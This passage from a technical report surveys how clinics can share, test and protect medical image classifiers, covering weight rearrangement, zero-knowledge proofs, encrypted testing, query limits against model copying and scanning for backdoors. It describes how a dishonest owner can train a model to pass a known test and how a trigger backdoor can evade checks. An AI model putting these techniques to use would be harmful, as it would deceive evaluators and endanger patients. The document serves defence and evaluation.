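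Oesch and colleagues propose a test that involves stealing one or more of the models, building attacks from them, and measuring how often the attacks work on devices that the attacker hasn't seen. The results should show how protection declines as the attacker captures more devices. Each model also has to be robust by itself, since variety doesn't protect a hospital whose own model the attacker has copied.

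The drawbacks may rule this approach out for clinic A. It would have to train, validate and update ten medical models instead of one, and a doctor who moves between hospitals might get different diagnoses for the same scan. Privacy would also be weaker, because if ten models are trained on the same patients with ε = 2 each, the total privacy loss can reach ε = 20 when someone collects them all.

### Weights that change at every start

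Oesch and colleagues also consider regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers. In the three-neuron network, clinic A could reorder the hidden neurons to match the new order of the weights (−5, 1, 2). The neurons then output 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 3 without any key. The clinic could also multiply all the weights of a hidden neuron by 10 and divide its weight in the next layer by 10.

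In general, suppose a hidden layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b) and the next computes Vh + c. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons and D one that multiplies each by a positive number. The server can replace the weights with

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

and get the same answers. This is not a lock, because a copy works as well as the original. It also has no effect on extraction through queries or on adversarial examples.

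Reordering the weights and multiplying them by positive numbers at every start is meant to disrupt side-channel attacks, which average many measurements of the same calculation. Measurements taken before and after a restart can no longer be combined in this way. However, an attacker can take many measurements between restarts, and changing the weights for every scan would take extra computing time. The method also hides the weights only partly, because reordering just moves the values and multiplying by a positive number leaves their signs unchanged.

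It doesn't suit every network either. It works exactly with ReLU, but scaling would change the answers of networks that use some other common functions, such as GELU. Rounding can also alter the results slightly. A 2024 patent application already describes the basic method, including new weights for every run. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method makes a usable model harder to steal than existing countermeasures do, such as running the calculations in random order.

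A thief could use the same rearrangement to scramble a watermark that clinic A reads from particular positions in the file. To read it, A would first have to match the neurons with those of its original and restore their order and scale. Rearranging the model also makes it harder to verify on the server, because the file's hash changes every time. The hash alone could no longer distinguish a rearranged classifier from a substituted one, so clinic B would need evidence that the server started from the signed model and used an approved program to rearrange it.

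## Letting others test and learn from a stored model

Clinic A stores its classifier so that clinic B can learn from it, but once B has learned what it needs, it has no reason to pay A or ask again. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962. Buyers cannot judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

Abdelmoniem and colleagues suggest rewarding owners with money or some mutual benefit. Requesters could report how much each model improved their accuracy, to guide the rewards. But if the amount B paid depended on its own report, B could save money by understating the improvement.

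*DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring deposits in a system where a model passes from one participant to the next and each trains it further. Anyone who wants the model first deposits more than it is worth, and gets the money back after producing an improved version that ranks among the best. The owner also pays a deposit, in case they send a fake. A recipient who keeps the model without training it forfeits the deposit, and so has in effect bought the model. But the deposit is only the price of one copy, so a recipient who resells the model to ten others could still make a profit.

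### Finding a model without revealing the search

Discovery is the least developed part of the vault proposal. Abdelmoniem and colleagues assumed in their experiments that requesters already knew where to find a model. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024) reviewed 71 studies in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* and listed registries and service discovery among the parts a decentralised system needs, but found no such network in wide use.

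The directory in the vault papers reveals information about both clinics. Its entries describe A's model, and B's searches show where B's classifier is weak. B can hide its searches by downloading the whole directory and searching it on its own computer, so the directory's operator learns only that B is looking for something. At 1 KB per entry, a directory of 10,000 models is only 10 MB.

Protecting A is harder because a vague entry is also less useful. B cannot tell from "Heart scans, accuracy above 85 per cent" whether the model recognises the one condition that B's classifier misses. But exact figures can reveal more than A intends. For instance, an accuracy of 66.7 per cent on a rare disease suggests that A tested the model on very few patients with it, perhaps only three.

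In *Towards Fundamentally Scalable Model Selection*, Wang, Zhuang and Lyu (2024) replace the description with a list of numbers. Everyone uses the same public image model as a reference, with several hundred features that each respond to a pattern in an image. Clinic A works out which of these features could together do the same job as its own model's features, gives each one a number between 0 and 1, and publishes the list. Clinic B makes its own list based on which reference features matter for its scans. To score a model, B takes the smaller of the two numbers in each position and adds them up.

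Suppose there are three features and B's list is (1, 0, 1). If A's list is (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.9 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.7. Another model with the list (0.1, 1, 0.3) scores 0.4, so B contacts A. No other owner learns that B was searching. In tests with 100 public image models, this method chose models that were competitive with the best candidates.

A competitor could still learn something about A's model from the list, by computing the list for heart scans and checking how well A's matches it. A dishonest owner could also publish a 1 in every position, which gets the highest possible score for every task. B therefore has to test any model it finds this way.

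Cryptography could let B and the owners compare their lists without publishing them. *SelectFormer* (2023) does something similar for buying training data. The buyer and seller jointly compare encrypted scores, and each comparison takes eight rounds of messages and 432 bytes. They still reveal the budget, the type of model and the number of data points to each other. A private search for models would probably have to reveal similar facts.

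### Cheating on a known test

The simplest way to test A's classifier is to run it on a public set of scans. This takes less than a minute on an ordinary GPU, but A can prepare for the test.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how a dishonest owner can train a model to be right on a test and wrong elsewhere. The owner trains it on the test examples with their correct labels, and on slightly altered copies of each example with wrong labels. One such model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the test and less than 30 per cent accurate on new examples of the same kind.

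The main experiments used decision trees and tables of personal data, such as credit records, so the figures may differ for image classifiers. Preliminary experiments suggest that variations of the attack also work on neural networks. Comparing the training data with the test data did not reliably expose the fraud, because the owner can add more copies of the test examples until the two sets look alike.

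An outside tester with unpublished scans can prevent this, as long as A doesn't get the scans. But A must trust the tester with the model, and B must trust the tester not to favor A. The scans also can't be reused if A learns them during the test, so the tester needs new ones each time.

Luck and colleagues solve this by having the owner commit to a model before anyone chooses the test data. Clinic A publishes a commitment, which can be a hash of the model together with a secret random number. The tester then draws new scans. If A changes the model after publishing the commitment, the two will no longer match. Luck and colleagues also examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to an owner who knew the test or forged the training data.

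The test must also be large enough. Suppose A claims an error rate of at most t, and the tester accepts the model if it gets at most a fraction t + δ of n new scans wrong. The chance of accepting a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ is then at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 scans, t = 10 per cent and δ = 2 per cent, this chance is below 0.1 per cent, so a model that passes almost certainly has an error rate of 14 per cent or less. But if only 100 of the scans show the condition B cares about, the same certainty requires δ to be about 19.5 per cent, and the test rules out only error rates above 49 per cent. The formula is cautious, but no formula can give much certainty from so few scans. B may have to collect cases from several hospitals.

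### Testing an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption lets someone test a model without being able to read it. In DeRelayL, the owner publishes a hash of the model. One participant then publishes an encryption key, which the owner uses to encrypt the model before publishing a hash of the encrypted model. A second participant releases the test data only after both hashes are published. The owner then publishes the model's answers and the encrypted model, and a third participant runs the encrypted model on the encrypted test data to check that the answers are genuine.

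The participant who created the key can decrypt the model. Duan and colleagues intend this as a reward for doing the work, but it would give clinic A's classifier to someone A did not choose. The check is also a problem, because it requires an encrypted answer from the model to equal a newly encrypted copy of the published answer. Secure public-key encryption includes randomness, so two encryptions of the same answer normally differ. Someone with the secret key would have to decrypt both to compare them.

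Duan and colleagues say homomorphic encryption takes more than 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. They simulated only the rewards, with 256 participants who all followed the rules, and did not test an encrypted model.

*slytHErin* (2023) describes a better arrangement for two clinics, which it calls "try-before-you-buy". Clinic A encrypts the model with its own key and sends it to clinic B, which runs it on its own scans and gets encrypted answers. A then decrypts the answers for B without learning what they are. B can, for example, add a secret number to each encrypted answer before sending it to A, then subtract the number from the decrypted result. B's scans never leave its building, and B cannot read the model's weights.

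A can also limit the trial by decrypting only a few hundred answers. But A could deliver a worse model after the sale, so B should run the delivered model on the same scans before paying in full.

### Proving accuracy without showing the model

Clinic A can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince B that the committed model gave certain answers, without revealing the weights. The proof system turns the model's calculation into polynomials, using whole numbers modulo a large prime. If A changes an answer, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so checking one random point almost always exposes the change. With a degree of one million and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of missing it is less than one in a trillion. The proof system uses random masks to keep the weights secret.

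*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proof systems for decision trees, image networks, language models and training itself. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) extended these systems to a classifier for ordinary photographs. South, Camuto and colleagues built a tool for many kinds of model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). *zkComposer* (2026) splits a proof into parts that run in parallel and compares this method with an older system, zkCNN.

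For language models, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the zkLLM system, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed DeepProve. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) let an auditor choose the test texts after the owner has committed to the model, as Luck and colleagues recommend. The table gives the time for one input or, for Liang and colleagues, one test sequence of 512 tokens. The measurements come from different computers, so they show only roughly how much time is needed.

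| System | Model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Image network, 19,800 weights | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| South and colleagues | Language model, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference* | MobileNet, for photographs | 41 minutes | 10 seconds |
| zkCNN, in *zkComposer* | Image network | 84 seconds | 0.0015 seconds |
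| DeepProve, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | Language model, 270 million weights | 27 minutes | 3.8 seconds |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

Liang and colleagues' figure covers only the model's main operations. Their system proves the score of a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers, so B should ask for that same copy. *zkComposer* reduced zkCNN's 84 seconds to 72 but used more memory. At 84 seconds per scan, proving 10,000 answers would take clinic A about ten days of computing. That is practical once per version, but hardly for every new requester.

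*Towards Verifiable AI* also presents a much faster method that takes milliseconds. But its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so clinic A could not use it without revealing part of the classifier.

A zero-knowledge proof keeps A's model private but doesn't necessarily protect B's patient data. In the schemes of Luck and Liang, the tester sends the test data to the owner, who needs it to compute the answers. *pvCNN* (2022) avoids this by running the first part of the network on encrypted test images and proving that both parts ran correctly.

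A also has to decide how much the proof should reveal. South and colleagues point out that if A publishes every answer with its proof, others can use those answers to train an imitation of the model. If A proves only the total score, the answers stay secret, but the proof takes more computation and a good average can hide poor results on a rare condition. A separate score for each diagnosis would be a reasonable compromise. In South and colleagues' system, the proof also reveals the model's general architecture.

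Clinic B can use the same technique later to check that a server still uses the model it tested. South and colleagues suggest demanding proofs for some of the answers after the server has given them. If the server used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of B's scans, checking 100 answers at random would have a 0.6 per cent chance of missing this.

Proofs about training are easier to cheat. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies how well a model should work on new data, but assumes the owner cannot forge the training set. Luck and colleagues show that an owner can pass a check for differentially private training while copying one person's record several times, which weakens that person's protection. They suggest each person could sign their own record, but leave an efficient way to do this to future work.

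### Choosing a test

The most practical way for clinic B to test clinic A's classifier is to run a small program in a TEE on the edge server. Both clinics approve the program, A supplies the classifier, B supplies its scans, and the program returns only the accuracy for each diagnosis. The program must refuse very small tests, because B could otherwise submit one scan at a time and learn the classifier's prediction for each.

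The times in the table are rough estimates for a classifier like ResNet-18. They assume 289 images a second on an ordinary GPU, 7.67 in an older TEE, a 10,000-fold slowdown for homomorphic encryption, and 84 seconds per proof.

| Method | Who can read the model, besides A | Who sees the test scans | Time for 10,000 scans | How A could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test on an ordinary server | The operator | Everyone | 35 seconds | Train on the test |
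| Outside tester | The tester | The tester | 35 seconds | Bribe the tester |
| Program in a TEE | Nobody | B | 22 minutes | Deliver another model |
| *slytHErin* | Nobody | B | At least 4 days | Deliver another model |
| DeRelayL | Whoever made the key | Everyone | At least 4 days | Collude with whoever picks the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | A and whoever checks | 10 days | Train on the test, if it is known in advance |

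The TEE is less secure than cryptography if the operator can attack the hardware, but in that case A should not run its classifier on that server at all.

### Three ways to pass on a model's knowledge

If the test goes well, clinic A can hand over the weights, answer B's queries, or let the edge server distil A's classifier into B's. A gives up the most control by handing over the weights, since it cannot take them back.

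If A only answers queries, it keeps the weights and can charge for each scan, but B can train its own classifier on the answers. Suppose A's model gives a scan probabilities of 70 per cent for pneumonia, 25 for tuberculosis and 5 for no disease. B adjusts its own probabilities q to minimise

−(0.70 log q₁ + 0.25 log q₂ + 0.05 log q₃),

which is lowest when B's probabilities match A's. The scan then teaches B's model not only that the likely diagnosis is pneumonia but also that the image looks somewhat like tuberculosis.

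Distillation on the edge server uses the same calculation, but the server can hide the answers from B. Both models and the scans must be inside a TEE. B keeps an improved classifier that A cannot withdraw, update or easily recognise by a watermark, so A should price this as a sale of knowledge rather than a rental. A can still limit how many scans the server uses.

### What the vault papers measured

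Abdelmoniem and colleagues tested whether learners benefit from each other's models. Ten learners trained separately on their own data, while hundreds or thousands of others trained a common model through federated learning. Each of the ten then obtained the common model and combined it with its own. The table gives their average gain in percentage points, with the results of Abdelmoniem's 2023 paper for comparison.

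| Task | Gain in 2023 | Gain in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying artificial data | No figure in the text | 12 |
| Recognising handwritten characters | More than 5 | 10 |
| Processing Reddit posts | Nearly 16 | 6 |

The gains for handwriting and Reddit differed greatly between the papers. The common model trained for 50 rounds in the 2023 paper and 500 in the 2024 paper. It worked badly for the ten learners on handwriting in 2023 and on Reddit in 2024. The results therefore support the idea that sharing can help, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how much clinic B would gain.

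According to the 2024 paper, its "distillation" was simple averaging of the models' weights. If a weight is 0.4 in one model and 0.8 in the other, it becomes 0.6. Averaging works only if both models have the same architecture and their corresponding neurons have similar roles. Two networks can give identical answers with their neurons in a different order, but averaging weights of 1 and −1 with weights of −1 and 1 leaves only zeros. The ten learners avoided this problem by starting from the common model. Clinic B, which already has its own classifier, would need real distillation.

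Averaging also requires readable weights, so the experiments cover the case where the owner gives others full access to them. They did not include an attacker or an owner who wanted to keep control of the model.

### Limiting what the answers teach

An owner who only answers queries can make the answers less useful for training an imitation. Zhao and colleagues describe capping the number of queries, rounding the answers, adding random noise, and watching for unusual patterns. They say the aim is to make an imitation as inaccurate as possible while keeping the change to legitimate answers below some limit.

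This aim is nearly contradictory for clinic B, because it would train its imitation on the same scans it needs diagnosed, so noise that misleads the imitation also misleads B's doctors. A copier can also average out much of the noise. If B submits 100 slightly shifted versions of a scan and each answer has independent noise of 10 percentage points, the average has noise of only 1 point. Reusing the same noise for similar scans would prevent this, but B's model would still average out many errors as it trained on thousands of different scans.

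Rounding does less harm to the doctors. Clinic A could return "pneumonia, high confidence" or only the diagnosis, instead of 87.3 per cent. B then learns less from each scan and needs more scans.

A cap on queries firmly limits how much training data B can collect, at least for a while. If B needs 10,000 answers to imitate the model and A allows 1,000 a month, collecting them takes ten months, and by then A may have a better version. But ten clinics that share their answers need only one month, and Zhao and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their queries to get around such limits. A cap low enough to stop copying may also allow too few queries for a busy clinic.

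The evidence suggests these limits work only when they are strict. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on a fully enclosed classifier, and it produced a nearly useless copy when it had few queries and only labels to learn from. The ML-Doctor tools, however, copied models well in the laboratory with plenty of suitable data. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to the limits. Clinic A should test its own limits by trying to copy its classifier with the number and type of answers it plans to allow.

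### Deposits with a hidden backdoor

A stored model may also be harmful. Suppose an attacker stores a classifier that works well but labels a scan "healthy" whenever a small white square appears in its corner. If none of the 10,000 test scans contains the square, the classifier passes. A zero-knowledge proof would not reveal the problem, because the high score it proves is correct. Testing on new scans drawn after the commitment would not reveal it either, since ordinary scans don't contain the square.

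Some backdoor scanners search for triggers. For each diagnosis, Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that diagnosis for every scan. If most diagnoses require changes to 2,000 pixels but "healthy" requires only 30, the model probably has a backdoor. The method works best on small, fixed triggers and can miss ones that cover the whole image faintly or change from scan to scan.

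Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can use a secure digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. A clean result from a scanner that relies on queries therefore lowers the risk of a backdoor but does not rule one out.

Encryption stops the operator from scanning deposited models. Clinic A could scan the model before encrypting it, but a dishonest owner would lie about the result. B can scan the model itself if it receives the weights, but if it only sends queries, it has to rely on somebody else to do it.

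The vault could instead run the scanner in a TEE. An approved program would decrypt the model, search for triggers and sign a statement that links the result to the hash of the encrypted file. The program should report only whether the model passed, because the trigger patterns it reconstructs could reveal features of the training scans, much as model inversion does. The owner and requesters should also agree on a date to repeat the backdoor test, since new methods may find backdoors that older ones missed.

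Distillation may remove a backdoor that scanning misses. If B trains its own classifier on A's answers to clean scans, the trigger may never appear in the training data. Watermarks often disappear for the same reason. Copying or averaging the weights gives less protection. When somebody finds a backdoor, the vault also has to warn everyone who built on that model, which is much easier if each entry records the model's parent, as in the protocol of Ali and colleagues.
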